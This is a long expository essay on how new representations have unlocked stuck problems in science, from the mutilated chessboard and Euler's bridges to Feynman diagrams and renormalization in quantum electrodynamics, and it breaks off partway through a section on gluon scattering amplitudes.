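# How changes of representation have unlocked stuck conceptual problems in science, and whether AI could propose them for AI alignment

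## What a change of representation is and how it can help

A representation is the form in which someone writes or pictures a problem, including its notation, its basic objects and the operations a solver may perform on them. A change of representation puts a problem into a different form to make progress on it. Some scientific problems stayed stuck until someone wrote them down differently. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems solve hard problems that people have posed, but it is less clear whether they can find better ways to pose them. That matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, because alignment researchers still disagree about the basic concepts.

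A standard small example is the mutilated chessboard, a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off an ordinary chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover them exactly? Someone who tries one arrangement after another will keep failing and learn little, because so many arrangements remain. Counting the squares by colour settles the question. Every domino covers one white square and one black, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it.

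In 1990 Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, published a study of how people arrive at this insight. They proposed that a solver first searches within a representation, for instance by trying out placements of dominoes, and searches for a new representation when that seems to lead nowhere. Their main finding, as summarised by Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich (1995) in *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?*, was that people who solved the puzzle quickly had noticed a wider variety of features that stay the same however one looks at the problem, and had noticed them sooner. The useful one was that a domino always covers two squares of different types, while the missing squares are of the same type. People who noticed this almost always went on to the proof.

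Wolf and colleagues accept Kaplan and Simon's finding but reject their theory that solvers search through a space of representations. They object that the theory fits any behaviour, since even a solver who never changes representation counts as searching a space with one member. The objection seems fair. Kaplan and Simon themselves left open how people narrow down the search for a new representation, which is what we would most like to know. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that the final representation may help only by conveying the fact about colours. If so, people who miss that fact should struggle even after someone tells them which representation to use. The puzzle is hard even on an ordinary chessboard, where the squares are already coloured.

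The feeling of insight is not a good gauge of a representation's worth either. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, found that chess experts solve the puzzle better than other people but have less of an "Aha!" experience. Presumably they think of the squares' colours more readily. We can trust the colouring because of the proof. A proof is one kind of independent check, a test of a representation that does not depend on whether it seems insightful.

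Simon also used a game called number scrabble. Two players take turns to pick numbers from 1 to 9, never the same number twice, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. With bare numbers this takes constant arithmetic. Now write the numbers in a magic square, a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

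Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and they are the eight lines of the grid. Picking a number is therefore the same as marking a square in noughts and crosses. A player who holds 2, 4 and 6 threatens to win with 5, 7 or 9. The opponent has to do several sums to spot this from the numbers, but on the grid anyone can see three corners with open lines between them. The online notes *Transparent representation* give the extreme form of the lesson Simon drew, that solving a problem means "representing it so as to make the solution transparent".

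### Informational and computational equivalence

Neither the colours nor the grid adds information. The colour of a square follows from its row and column, and the magic square follows from arithmetic. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, supplied the vocabulary for what does change. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a solver can infer from each one everything that is in the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy in one is quick and easy in the other. Simon had drawn the distinction in the 1970s, during a dispute among psychologists over whether people think in mental images, as Waszek (2022) recounts in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*

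Larkin and Simon's first worked example is a physics problem with two weights, three pulleys and several ropes. The task is to find how heavy the second weight must be, relative to the first, for everything to hang still. They present the problem in two ways to an idealised solver who knows the same laws of statics each time. In one version, the facts are listed in the order sentences would give them. In the other, the solver looks facts up by location, as a person does with a sketch. The reasoning takes seven steps either way. If the first weight is 1, the rope holding it has tension 1, and so does the rope on the far side of its pulley. The rope carrying that pulley must then have tension 2, and so on until the second weight comes out at 5.

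With the list, however, the solver has to search for the relevant facts again at each step, and Larkin and Simon counted 138 entries to examine in total. When the facts were arranged by location, the next one needed was at the current spot or beside it, so hardly any search remained. They based the count on an assumed simple rule for scanning the list and did not time people, so it is more an illustration of the gain than a measurement.

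Their second example, from school geometry, shows a different advantage. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines, and the task is to prove that the two triangles they form are congruent. The proof depends on certain angles that are missing from the problem's wording. Drawing the four lines also produces these angles, but a solver working only from the text must construct each one.

How much a representation helps depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon treat a representation as data together with procedures for using them, so a diagram is of little use to someone who lacks the procedures. Physics professors complain that students will not draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon think this is because the students lack those procedures. They also give the example of Serbian and Croatian, which are nearly the same language when spoken but were written in different alphabets. Readers brought up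 on one alphabet could read newspapers in the other only with great difficulty. A new representation can therefore look worthless to people who have not yet learned to use it.

### Trivial and significant reformulations

Some rewritings, such as writing "V" for "5" or swapping right-handed coordinates for left-handed ones in physics, achieve nothing because every argument goes through exactly as before. Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, calls these trivial notational variants. Hunt counts a reformulation as significant when it changes what one needs to know, or what is enough to know, to explain something. Hunt admits that the border between the two kinds is hard to draw precisely, but there are clear cases on both sides.

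One of his clear cases comes from classical mechanics. The Lagrangian form describes a system by its positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian form by its positions and momenta. Physicists can translate one into the other without loss, at least for a well-behaved class of systems. For a system with *n* coordinates, the Lagrangian form gives *n* equations that involve second derivatives with respect to time, and the Hamiltonian gives 2*n* equations with only first derivatives.

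The difference between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms matters when the system has a symmetry. Suppose the behaviour of a spinning top does not depend on the angle through which it has turned about the vertical. That angle then appears in neither form, and the corresponding momentum stays constant. The angle's velocity may still vary, and the Lagrangian calculation has to keep track of it because that form uses velocities. In the Hamiltonian form, one can replace the momentum with a fixed number, which removes a degree of freedom from the problem without changing the physics.

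An instrumentalist would say that this gain is only one of convenience. On this view, forms of representation are tools, and a being with unlimited time and patience would have no reason to prefer one to another. Waszek (2026), in *On the epistemic gain of dispensable applications of mathematics*, quotes a similar idea from Carl Hempel. In 1945 Hempel compared mathematics to a "juice extractor", because it can't yield more factual content than the assumptions already contain, though it often yields more than anyone expected.

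Hunt does not deny that labour is saved, but he replies that the saving comes from a deeper difference in what depends on what. The top's calculation can do without one variable because of the structure of the theory, whether the person calculating is fast or slow. The patient being who only ever used the Lagrangian form would get every prediction right and could still fail to know this. Hunt's reply works against the claim that only convenience changes, but it does not make significance a measure of usefulness. A clumsy rewriting that requires extra knowledge also passes his test. Waszek gives an example of a notation that fails the test but still helps. Descartes stacked the terms of a coefficient inside tall vertical brackets, where we would use parentheses, and this left them already lined up for addition.

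### How leaving things out can help

One reason a different form can make a solution easier to find is that somebody has already done the work in that form. Waszek compares the solver to a traveller who has to get through thick forest along a river. If there is a highway on the far bank, it is worth crossing over, driving, and crossing back, even though the ground there is no easier. Waszek calls this the "pre-existing highway effect", and number scrabble is a pure case of it. The grid helps because people already know how to play noughts and crosses.

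This cannot be the whole explanation, because people sometimes invent the new form for the problem at hand. Waszek's example is the bridges of Königsberg. The puzzle is whether a walker can cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once, and Leonhard Euler proved in a paper of 1741 that no one can. Today the proof is an exercise in graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines that join them, but graph theory did not exist when Euler wrote. He gave each area of land a capital letter and each bridge a small one, wrote a walk as a string of letters, and then dropped the small letters, so a walk over seven bridges became a string of eight capitals. The number of bridges that touch an area determines how often its letter must occur, so an area with three bridges must appear twice and one with five must appear three times. Königsberg had three areas with three bridges and one with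 five, so the string would need nine letters, one more than the eight it can have.

Waszek argues, following the philosopher Ken Manders, that such a notation helps because of what it cannot express. Someone thinking about walks through the real city can consider any number of facts about them, such as whether a walk follows a certain street, which Euler's capital letters cannot record. This leaves fewer candidate steps in an argument, so even a blind search will reach the right ones sooner, provided the notation can still express them.

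Euler's letters help only because the solution happens not to depend on the streets, and Waszek concedes that the account cannot predict which restrictions will be helpful. Counting colours on the chessboard, for example, discards the position of every square. This is harmless when only two squares are missing, because dominoes can always cover the rest if one missing square is black and the other white. But suppose both neighbours of a corner square are removed, along with two squares of the corner's colour elsewhere. The colours still balance, so a solver who only counted them would not notice that no domino can cover the corner.

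Waszek also cautions that we cannot tell from Euler's paper how he found the solution. Euler may have seen it first and devised the letters afterwards to explain it.

### New notation, new objects, new questions

Changes of representation differ in depth, and the famous cases tend to mix several kinds. Some changes are new notations for an existing theory. Hamiltonian mechanics is an example, and Feynman diagrams, the line drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles, seem at first to be another. Anyone who doubts a result in the new notation can, in principle, translate it back and check.

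New basic objects are harder to check. When Descartes and Albert Girard used algebra on geometrical problems in the early 17th century, some of their equations had negative solutions, although they had set up the equations for lengths, which cannot be negative. Both men noticed that they could systematically interpret these solutions as segments running in the opposite direction, though it was not obvious why this worked. A fuller mapping between numbers and directed segments explains it, but Waszek notes that such an explanation may come many years after the practice. Until then, the main evidence for the new objects is that they keep giving right answers.

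A change of representation can also replace the question. The Königsberg puzzle was about one city, but Euler also considered which layouts of land and bridges allow a walk that crosses every bridge exactly once. Causal diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, likewise direct attention to what would happen if someone intervened. The risk is that a correct answer to the new question may not answer the old one. Euler's general answer plainly covers Königsberg, but when a problem is vaguer, people may not notice that the question has changed. "Reframing" is a useful word for a change that alters the question or the concepts used to state the problem, since new notation alone does neither.

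### Whether the new form was needed

How much credit a new representation deserves depends on whether people solved the problem without it, or could have. Waszek calls a piece of mathematics dispensable if every conclusion it leads to that can be stated without it could also be reached without it. It is indispensable if at least one of those conclusions could not be reached without it, perhaps because the new mathematics brings extra assumptions.

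Shmuel Winograd found a proof that doesn't need the chessboard's colours. The top row of the cut board has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must stick out into the second row. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares to cover, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must also stick out into the third row, and so on down the board. There are seven such crossings between rows, each with an odd number of vertical dominoes, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same argument on the columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too. The total number of dominoes must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31.

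Winograd's proof is easy to check but was probably harder to think of. Waszek holds that dispensable mathematics helps mainly in finding solutions, and that a proof's length is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. His example from real mathematics is the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The first proofs used real or complex analysis. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg later found a proof that uses neither and is quite short, though intricate. The analytic proofs came first, which suggests that they were easier to find, but as Waszek says, there could be many accidental reasons for the order of discovery.

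Occasionally someone can prove that the old form is worse. In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy stated the chessboard puzzle in formal logic as a challenge to theorem-proving programs. Later researchers showed that if a program starts from McCarthy's statement and uses resolution, a standard inference rule, the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. Short proofs exist if the program may introduce additional variables. Such clean comparisons are rare in the history of science. More often the evidence is a rival who got the same result in the old form, or a later proof that doesn't use the new one, and we have to judge from that how much work the new form saved.

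## Feynman diagrams and the infinities of quantum electrodynamics

Richard Feynman devised his diagrams in 1947 and 1948 to calculate how particles scatter off, create or destroy one another in quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of electrons, light and electromagnetic forces. More precise calculations in QED had been failing since the early 1930s. By 1949 physicists knew how to carry them as far as their patience allowed. The diagrams often get the credit, much of it deserved, although others had found a way around the worst obstacle without them.

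### Two troubles with the old calculations

In quantum electrodynamics (QED), two electrons repel each other by exchanging virtual photons, which are short-lived particles of light. They may exchange any number of photons, and a full calculation adds up all the cases. In the 1930s, physicists got reasonable answers if they included only the simplest case, the exchange of a single photon. When they tried to improve the answer by including the next case, it became infinite. *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (Kaiser, 2005) explains that this happened because a virtual photon can have any amount of energy as long as it disappears quickly enough, and the calculation had to include all those energies.

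Even apart from the infinities, the calculations were very hard to get right. In the mid-1930s one of Werner Heisenberg's students attempted the first round of corrections to a single problem and got hundreds of terms, some four or five lines long. It was easy to confuse two terms or leave one out.

Some of this labour came from the way physicists pictured empty space. In Paul Dirac's theory, space contained an infinite "sea" of electrons with negative energy, and a positron, the electron's antiparticle, was a hole in the sea. Schweber (1986), in *Feynman and the visualization of space-time processes*, reports a talk from January 1949 in which Feynman complained that this made even the simplest processes complicated, because physicists had to keep track of the whole sea as well as the few real particles.

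### From a diagram to a formula

One of the first diagrams Feynman published shows two electrons exchanging one photon. Time runs up the page and space runs across it, so each point represents a place and a time. Two straight lines represent the electrons, which start at points 1 and 2 at the bottom and end at points 3 and 4 at the top. A wavy line represents the photon, which leaves the second electron at point 6 and reaches the first at point 5.

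Each part of the drawing stands for one factor in a formula:

| Part of the diagram | Factor |
|---|---|
| The first electron travels from 1 to 5 | K(5,1) |
| The second electron travels from 2 to 6 | K(6,2) |
| The second electron emits the photon at 6 | eγ |
| The photon travels from 6 to 5 | δ(5,6) |
| The first electron absorbs the photon at 5 | eγ |
| The electrons travel on to 3 and 4 | K(3,5) and K(4,6) |

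K and δ are amplitudes, complex numbers that physicists multiply and add before squaring the size of the total to get a probability. The letter e is the electron's charge, and γ stands for arrays of numbers that keep track of its spin. Nobody observes where the photon set out or arrived, so one multiplies the factors and then adds up the product over all possible positions of points 5 and 6. With some indices left out, the result that Kaiser (2020), in *Teaching Feynman's Tools*, sets beside the drawing is

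−ie² ∫∫ K(3,5) K(4,6) γ γ δ(5,6) K(5,1) K(6,2) dτ₅ dτ₆

where the two integral signs stand for the adding up.

Points 5 and 6 range over all times, so this one expression covers both emission of the photon by the first electron and emission by the second. In more complicated diagrams, an electron line between two vertices may also run backwards in time, and Feynman counted such a line as a positron. Physicists working without the diagrams often had to treat these possibilities as separate terms.

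The diagrams also make it easy to see which terms are small, because one only has to count vertices, the points where a photon line meets an electron line. Each vertex contributes a factor of e, and every exchanged photon has two ends, so one more photon multiplies the amplitude by e², which is about 1/137 in the units physicists use here. Exchanging two photons should matter less than a hundredth as much as exchanging one, and exchanging three less than a ten-thousandth. The founders of QED already knew this, which is why they hoped a few terms would be enough.

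For two photons there are nine diagrams, and the calculation needs all of them. In two, both photons cross from one electron to the other. In the other seven, only one photon crosses, and either an electron emits and reabsorbs a photon or the crossing photon briefly turns into an electron and a positron. The infinities from high energies are in these seven. Drawing the diagrams showed where each infinity arose but did not remove it.

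### Path counting and the quivering electron

*Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise* (Wüthrich 2013), which draws on Feynman's unpublished manuscripts, traces his diagrams to his attempt to understand the Dirac equation, the equation for the electron that Dirac had published in 1928. Most other accounts say that Feynman wanted to keep long calculations in order. In 1947 he wrote to his friend Theodore Welton that he was "struggling with the Dirac Eqn". He wanted to understand what the equation described, from as many points of view as possible, not to question it or find a new way to solve it. He hoped that a slight change to one of the resulting pictures would clear up the infinities.

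Taken literally, the equation implies that an electron always moves at the speed of light, which relativity forbids for anything with mass. Gregory Breit and Erwin Schrödinger had proposed that the electron quivers back and forth and that we observe only its average motion, which is slower. Feynman tried to build a calculation on this idea. He reduced space to one dimension and divided space and time into a grid, on which the electron moves left or right at the speed of light and may reverse direction at each step.

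In this model each reversal multiplies a path's amplitude by the same small factor, which Feynman gave in his 1965 Nobel lecture as *i* times the length of a time step. To find the amplitude for getting from one point to another, he counted the zigzag paths with each possible number of reversals, multiplied each count by the factor raised to that number, and added the results. As the steps become shorter, the total approaches a solution of the one-dimensional Dirac equation. He hoped to find an equally simple rule for three dimensions of space, but never did.

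Positrons made the paths harder to count. Feynman's former supervisor, John Wheeler, had suggested that a positron is an electron moving backwards in time. A path could then turn back and form a loop, so there were infinitely many paths between any two points, even on a grid. Feynman noticed that every path with a loop cancelled another that went round the same loop the other way, so he dropped the loops.

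He then got stuck trying to let two electrons act on each other. He managed it only when the interaction stopped after a certain time, and wrote in his notes that "this stinks".

At that point Feynman gave up the quivering electron. He kept K, the amplitude in the formula above for an electron to get from one point to another, but stopped trying to describe how the electron got there. He then modified the classical expression for the force between two charges and placed it beside the Ks, where it looked like the amplitude for a photon to travel from one charge to the other. The diagrams came out of this coarser model, so they too resulted partly from leaving out detail.

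### Absorbing the infinities into mass and charge

The method for removing the infinities had a different origin. At a conference on Shelter Island, New York, in June 1947, Willis Lamb presented a measurement of a small gap between two energy levels of hydrogen that the Dirac equation predicts to be equal. At the same meeting, Hendrik Kramers proposed a way to deal with the electron's infinite mass.

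An electron's own electromagnetic field acts back on it and adds to its mass. QED gives an infinite value for this addition. But nobody can weigh an electron without its field, so experiments measure only the sum of the electron's original mass and the addition, and that sum is finite. Kramers suggested expressing every result in terms of the measured mass. Physicists call this renormalization and also apply it to the electron's charge.

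Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell, tried the idea on Lamb's measurement soon after the conference. He compared the infinite energy of an electron in a hydrogen atom with that of a free electron, and discarded the part that only represented the change in mass. The remainder was about 1000 megacycles, close to the measured gap. Bethe used no diagrams, ignored relativity, and had to cut off the highest energies by hand. Feynman later called the calculation "the most important discovery in the history of the theory of quantum electrodynamics".

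Feynman's contribution was a way to do this that respected relativity. In Schweber's account, Feynman pretended that the laws of electrodynamics change below some very short distance, which made the addition to the mass finite. The size of the addition depended on the distance he chose. But once he wrote the other results in terms of the measured mass, they hardly depended on that distance, and he could let it shrink to zero.

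### The talk at Pocono

Feynman presented his methods in the spring of 1948 to 28 theorists at the Pocono Manor Inn in Pennsylvania. He spoke late in the day, after Julian Schwinger of Harvard had lectured for hours on his own way of removing the infinities. The audience had interrupted Schwinger whenever he turned from mathematics to physical argument, so Bethe advised Feynman to stick to the mathematics. This was bad advice, because no one else there knew Feynman's mathematics, and he could not derive all of it.

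Dirac kept asking whether the theory was unitary, that is, whether its probabilities added up to one. Edward Teller objected that Feynman let electrons break the exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from being in the same state. Niels Bohr thought the lines were trajectories and reminded Feynman that quantum mechanics does not allow particles to have trajectories. Others asked what rules the diagrams followed, and Feynman gave up in despair.

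Bohr later apologised for having misunderstood. Wüthrich thinks the drawings were not the main reason for the resistance. Feynman still treated electrons as particles with wave functions, while physicists at the time treated them as quanta of a field, so his theory looked out of date.

Afterwards Feynman and Schwinger compared results in the hallway. Neither understood the other's method, but their answers agreed and they could match up many of the terms. Feynman learned more from this agreement than from the audience's reaction, because the two methods had little in common.

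He needed such comparisons because he had guessed many of his rules. He had fixed some of the signs by trial and error, and he tested the results against problems that others had already solved. Feynman called this "semi-empirical shenanigans". In January 1949 he heard that J. Robert Oppenheimer had rejected Murray Slotnick's calculation of how an electron interacts with a neutron because it contradicted a new theorem. Feynman worked out a more general form of the problem in an evening, and his answer agreed with Slotnick's where the two overlapped. Slotnick had needed six months. This overstates the advantage of the diagrams a little, since Feynman had calculated only the difference between the neutron and the proton, while Slotnick had treated each separately. But Slotnick's result was correct, and Feynman later found the mistake in the theorem.

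Feynman's picture also misled him. If a diagram shows an electron's journey from a source to a detector, a closed loop that touches neither looks unnatural, and he suspected that such loops were not real. In July 1948 he still called their effects uncertain. The following year he conceded that they seemed necessary, because without them the probabilities did not add up to one. By his estimate, the loops should reduce Lamb's gap of roughly 1000 megacycles by about 20 megacycles, and he joined in a more exact calculation that could help settle whether they were real.

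### Dyson's rules and his argument about every order

Freeman Dyson, who had come from England in 1947 to study with Bethe, was the first person to learn both Feynman's and Schwinger's methods properly. He talked with Feynman for months and drove across the country with him in the summer of 1948, then heard Schwinger lecture at a summer school in Michigan. That autumn he moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and wrote two papers, which both appeared before Feynman's own.

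In the first paper, Dyson showed that Feynman's and Schwinger's theories were equivalent. He added that Feynman's version simplified the work more as problems became more complicated. The papers also contained what the audience at Pocono had asked for: step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and turning them into formulas, with a derivation from field theory. Dyson kept the drawings almost the same but changed what the lines meant. In Feynman's papers they stood for particles travelling from one point to another, and in Dyson's they stood for certain averages of quantum fields in empty space.

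Dyson's second paper, *The S Matrix in Quantum Electrodynamics* (1949), deals with the infinities at any order, meaning any number of factors of 1/137. Until then Feynman, Schwinger and, in Japan, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga had handled only the first round of corrections in a few problems. There are infinitely many higher orders, so nobody could check them one by one.

Dyson got round this by taking diagrams apart. Some pieces of a complicated diagram elaborate a line, so an electron or photon goes in and the same kind of particle comes out. Other pieces elaborate a vertex, and have two electron lines and one photon line leading out of them. Dyson replaced each piece with a plain line or vertex until he was left with what he called an irreducible graph. To make up for what he had removed, he corrected the factors for the lines and vertices.

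Counting powers of energy shows why these pieces are the important ones. Suppose that a piece of a diagram has E electron lines and P photon lines leading out of it. Leaving aside any infinities in smaller parts inside it, its integral grows with energy at most as the power

4 − 3E/2 − P

If this number is negative, the integral is finite unless a smaller part of the diagram is infinite. Two electrons scattering off each other have E = 4 and P = 0, which gives −2. A correction to an electron line gives 1, a correction to a photon line gives 2, and a correction to a vertex gives 0, so all three can be infinite. The only other candidates are closed loops with one, three or four photon lines attached, and these either cancel or are finite. The formula does not depend on the number of vertices inside the piece, so the same three kinds of correction account for the infinities at every order.

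The infinite parts always have the form of a change in the electron's mass or charge. Using the measured mass and charge therefore removes the infinities from every diagram, however complicated. Dyson was struck by how easily this worked, and wrote that the "automatic disappearance of the divergences is an empirical fact".

The argument left difficulties unresolved in diagrams where infinite pieces overlap, which Abdus Salam took up in 1951. Dyson also acknowledged that he had not shown that the corrections, each now finite, add up to a finite total. Physicists came to realise that they do not, so finite answers at every order could not prove the theory consistent. Blum (2026) begins his history of the later debates with this setback.

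Feynman was never satisfied with renormalization. In his Nobel lecture he said that it swept the difficulties under the rug, and *A Path to Quantum Electrodynamics* (Schwinger, 1989) quotes him calling it "a dippy process" about twenty years later. Henri Epstein and Vladimir Glaser answered part of his complaint in 1973 with a mathematically rigorous account of renormalization (nLab, *Schwinger-Tomonaga-Feynman-Dyson*), but it works order by order and does not settle whether the whole theory is consistent.

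### How the diagrams spread

Many good physicists found the diagrams difficult even with Dyson's instructions. In early 1950 a graduate student and two postdocs exchanged long letters about why they kept getting three different answers to the same calculation. In 1953 a Stanford professor recommending a former student thought it worth mentioning that the student understood the technique.

People mostly learned to use the diagrams from one another. At the Institute, Dyson shared an office with the other young theorists, trained them and organised joint calculations. They then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Kaiser counted 114 authors who used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. More than four fifths of the articles came from these theorists or people they had trained. Of the authors outside this network, all but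 two had dealt with Feynman directly.

The users were also young. Kaiser found that 37% of first-time users were graduate students and 45% were postdocs, and nearly all the rest had held a doctorate for less than seven years. A student at the University of Pennsylvania, where nobody belonged to the network, was advised to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school.

The Cold War was a rough test of whether physicists could learn the diagrams from print alone. Soviet physicists had the published papers but could not meet American colleagues. Their journals published no articles with Feynman diagrams before 1952 and only twelve from then until 1954. Six of these were by one man, who had spent a full year studying Feynman's and Dyson's papers for secret work on the hydrogen bomb. So physicists could learn the method from print, but only slowly. Larkin and Simon's point that a diagram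 is useless without the procedures for reading it applied even to professional physicists who had the instructions.

This history suggests that neither the early reception of a representation nor its popularity is a good guide to its value. Fewer than a fifth of the articles in Kaiser's count used the diagrams for the high-order QED calculations at which they excelled. More than half were about nuclear particles, for which the method wasn't justified. The number that replaces 1/137 for nuclear forces is larger than one (experiments of the time put it between 7 and 57), so adding vertices made the terms larger, and there was no good reason to stop after the first few. In 1951 Feynman himself warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any calculation of this kind that used his diagrams. Physicists kept drawing them, sometimes only to record which particles took part in a reaction. They had no rules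 that justified this kind of calculation for the strong nuclear force until 1973.

### Whether the diagrams unlocked the problem

Physicists did not need the diagrams to get a finite answer from the first round of corrections. Bethe made the first estimate. Tomonaga had developed a suitable form of the theory during the war, and Schwinger independently arrived at a similar one, which he used to calculate both the shift that Lamb had measured and a small correction to the electron's magnetism. When Tomonaga, Schwinger and Feynman shared the Nobel Prize in 1965, Dyson called their success "a victory of conservatism". In his view, they had kept Dirac's physics and changed only the mathematics built on it.

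Feynman also judged his work modestly. He had set out to find a new theory without infinities, but he told Schweber that he "hadn't fixed" what he had wanted to fix. In his Nobel lecture he said he had re-expressed what physicists already knew in a form much better suited to calculation. He also said neither the sums over paths nor the idea of positrons as electrons moving backwards in time had been strictly necessary.

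The diagrams helped far more with the other problem, the amount of algebra. Dyson recalled that one calculation for Bethe took him several months and several hundred sheets of paper, while Feynman could get the same answer at a blackboard in half an hour. Schwinger said, somewhat unkindly, that Feynman diagrams "brought computation to the masses". Two of Dyson's colleagues at the Institute, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, soon worked out the next correction to the electron's magnetism. They got 1.001147, in units where the uncorrected value is 1, which agreed very well with the experiments of the time. Eight years later, other physicists found mistakes in their algebra that changed the fifth decimal place. Karplus and Kroll had used the diagrams to find which integrals to do, but they still had to do them correctly.

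The faster method was more than a convenience, as Feynman himself sometimes recognized. He told a student newspaper in 1965 that "if the efficiency is increased enough, it itself is practically a discovery". The method also made new tests of the theory possible in practice, because a correction has to be calculated before it can be compared with a measurement.

Dyson's general argument is the best evidence that the diagrams did more than save time. It covers all possible diagrams at once, and it depends on identifying which pieces sit inside others and how many lines lead out of each. A drawing shows these facts directly. The equivalent list of algebraic terms contains them too, but someone would have to work them out. Someone could presumably have found the argument in Schwinger's notation, and Epstein and Glaser's construction, which uses a condition about cause and effect to go from each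 order to the next, does not depend on diagrams. But that construction came 24 years later. As far as the historical record goes, the result did not require diagrams, though they were a great help in finding it.

Historians and philosophers disagree about whether Feynman's diagrams also changed the physics. Schweber writes that they developed as a shorthand, which helped Feynman turn his sums over paths into the expressions he had to calculate. The philosopher James Robert Brown likewise holds that Feynman created them to keep track of enormous calculations. Brown denies that they depict anything physical, and argues that we see lines on paper and do not visualise a process.

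Wüthrich (2010), in *The Genesis of Feynman Diagrams*, replies that a diagram can be both a tool for calculating and a representation of a process. He compares Feynman's drawings with those physicists had used before for the same phenomena. The older ones, adapted from atomic physics, had horizontal lines for energy levels and showed a process as a series of jumps between them. In Feynman's, particles travel freely between points where they appear or disappear, and every process in QED is built from one basic event, the emission or absorption of a photon by an electron or positron. This gave Feynman and Dyson a definite place to look for the source of the infinities. Wüthrich therefore credits them with a new conceptual framework as well as a powerful way to calculate.

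The manuscripts support Wüthrich's account of the diagrams' origin. Feynman was looking for a physical picture in 1947, and the quivering electron was poorly suited to bookkeeping. It is harder to say that the picture made the diagrams succeed, because the method worked better after Dyson replaced Feynman's travelling particles with averages of fields. Both versions divide every process into lines and vertices. That division was a conceptual change, and it makes the diagrams a significant reformulation in Hunt's sense, because it changed what a physicist had to know to locate an infinity. But physicists can use it without believing that the lines show what electrons do. Schweber's position is closer to this than the word "shorthand" suggests, since he also says that the diagrams represent the theory's logical content and that this enabled Dyson to see its structure.

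In his Nobel lecture, Feynman argued more generally that two theories may make all the same predictions and still suggest different changes to someone who wants to go beyond them, so physicists benefit from knowing several versions. His own career shows the idea's promise and its risk, since his unusual point of view led him to the diagrams but also to doubts about the closed loops.

The division into lines and vertices also does not make every calculation manageable, because the number of diagrams grows quickly with each round of corrections. The calculation for an electron scattering from an electromagnetic field starts with one diagram and then adds a few more, but by 2005 Tom Kinoshita at Cornell had carried it to a stage with 891. In the theory of the strong nuclear force, physicists found that many diagrams can add up to a very short answer that is hard to guess from any one of them.

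## Gluon scattering, where Feynman diagrams hid a simple answer

Gluons carry the strong nuclear force. Unlike photons, which carry the electromagnetic force, gluons act directly on one another, so their diagrams contain vertices where three or four gluon lines meet. The number of diagrams therefore grows quickly as more gluons are involved, even in the first approximation, called tree level, which includes only diagrams without closed loops. When two gluons collide, there are 4 tree-level diagrams if two gluons come out, 25 if three do, 220 if four do, and more than ten million if eight do.

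The case with four outgoing gluons occurs about 100,000 times a second at the Large Hadron Collider, as Turok (2011) notes in *Beyond Feynman's diagrams*, and physicists have to predict it accurately so that they can subtract it when they look for anything new. It has 220 diagrams, not the 240 sometimes given: 105 have only three-line vertices, 105 have one four-line vertex and 10 have two. In 1985 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor of Fermilab calculated the sum of these diagrams. A year later they published a one-line formula for many of these amplitudes, and for the corresponding ones with any number of gluons.

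### Helicity, spinors and the Parke–Taylor formula

A gluon has plus helicity if its spin points along its direction of motion, and minus helicity if its spin points against it. Physicists usually treat every gluon in a formula as outgoing, so they reverse the momentum and helicity of incoming ones. At tree level, the amplitude for ordinary momenta is zero if all the gluons, or all but one, have plus helicity. The simplest nonzero amplitudes have two minus gluons and any number of plus gluons. Parke and Taylor's formula covers these and their mirror images, in which plus and minus are swapped. For six gluons, that is 30 of the 50 helicity patterns with nonzero amplitudes. The other 20, with three plus and three minus gluons, have longer formulas.

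The formula is short partly because of the variables. A massless particle has an energy E and a momentum with components p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the speed of light is 1, then E² = p₁² + p₂² + p₃². Now arrange the four numbers like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| E + p₃ | p₁ − ip₂ |
| p₁ + ip₂ | E − p₃ |

The determinant of this array is E² − p₁² − p₂² − p₃², which is zero, so each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The two row numbers form a spinor called λ, and the two column numbers form a spinor called λ̃. Any momentum built from such spinors belongs to a massless particle, so physicists don't have to impose that condition separately.

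For two gluons *i* and *j*, the angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ is the first number of λᵢ times the second of λⱼ, minus the second of λᵢ times the first of λⱼ. The square bracket [ij] is the same combination of λ̃ᵢ and λ̃ⱼ. In ordinary spacetime the two brackets have the same size, and both are zero when the gluons move in the same direction.

Gluons also carry colour, the strong force's version of charge. Physicists split an amplitude into pieces, one for each order in which the gluons can be arranged around a ring, and the colours determine how to combine the pieces. For the order 1, 2, …, *n*, with minus helicity for gluons *r* and *s*, the Parke–Taylor formula is

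A = i ⟨rs⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩ ⋯ ⟨n1⟩)

apart from the strength of the force and a factor that enforces conservation of momentum. The numerator contains only the two minus gluons, and the denominator goes once round the ring.

For four gluons, with 1 and 2 minus, this gives

A = i ⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨41⟩)

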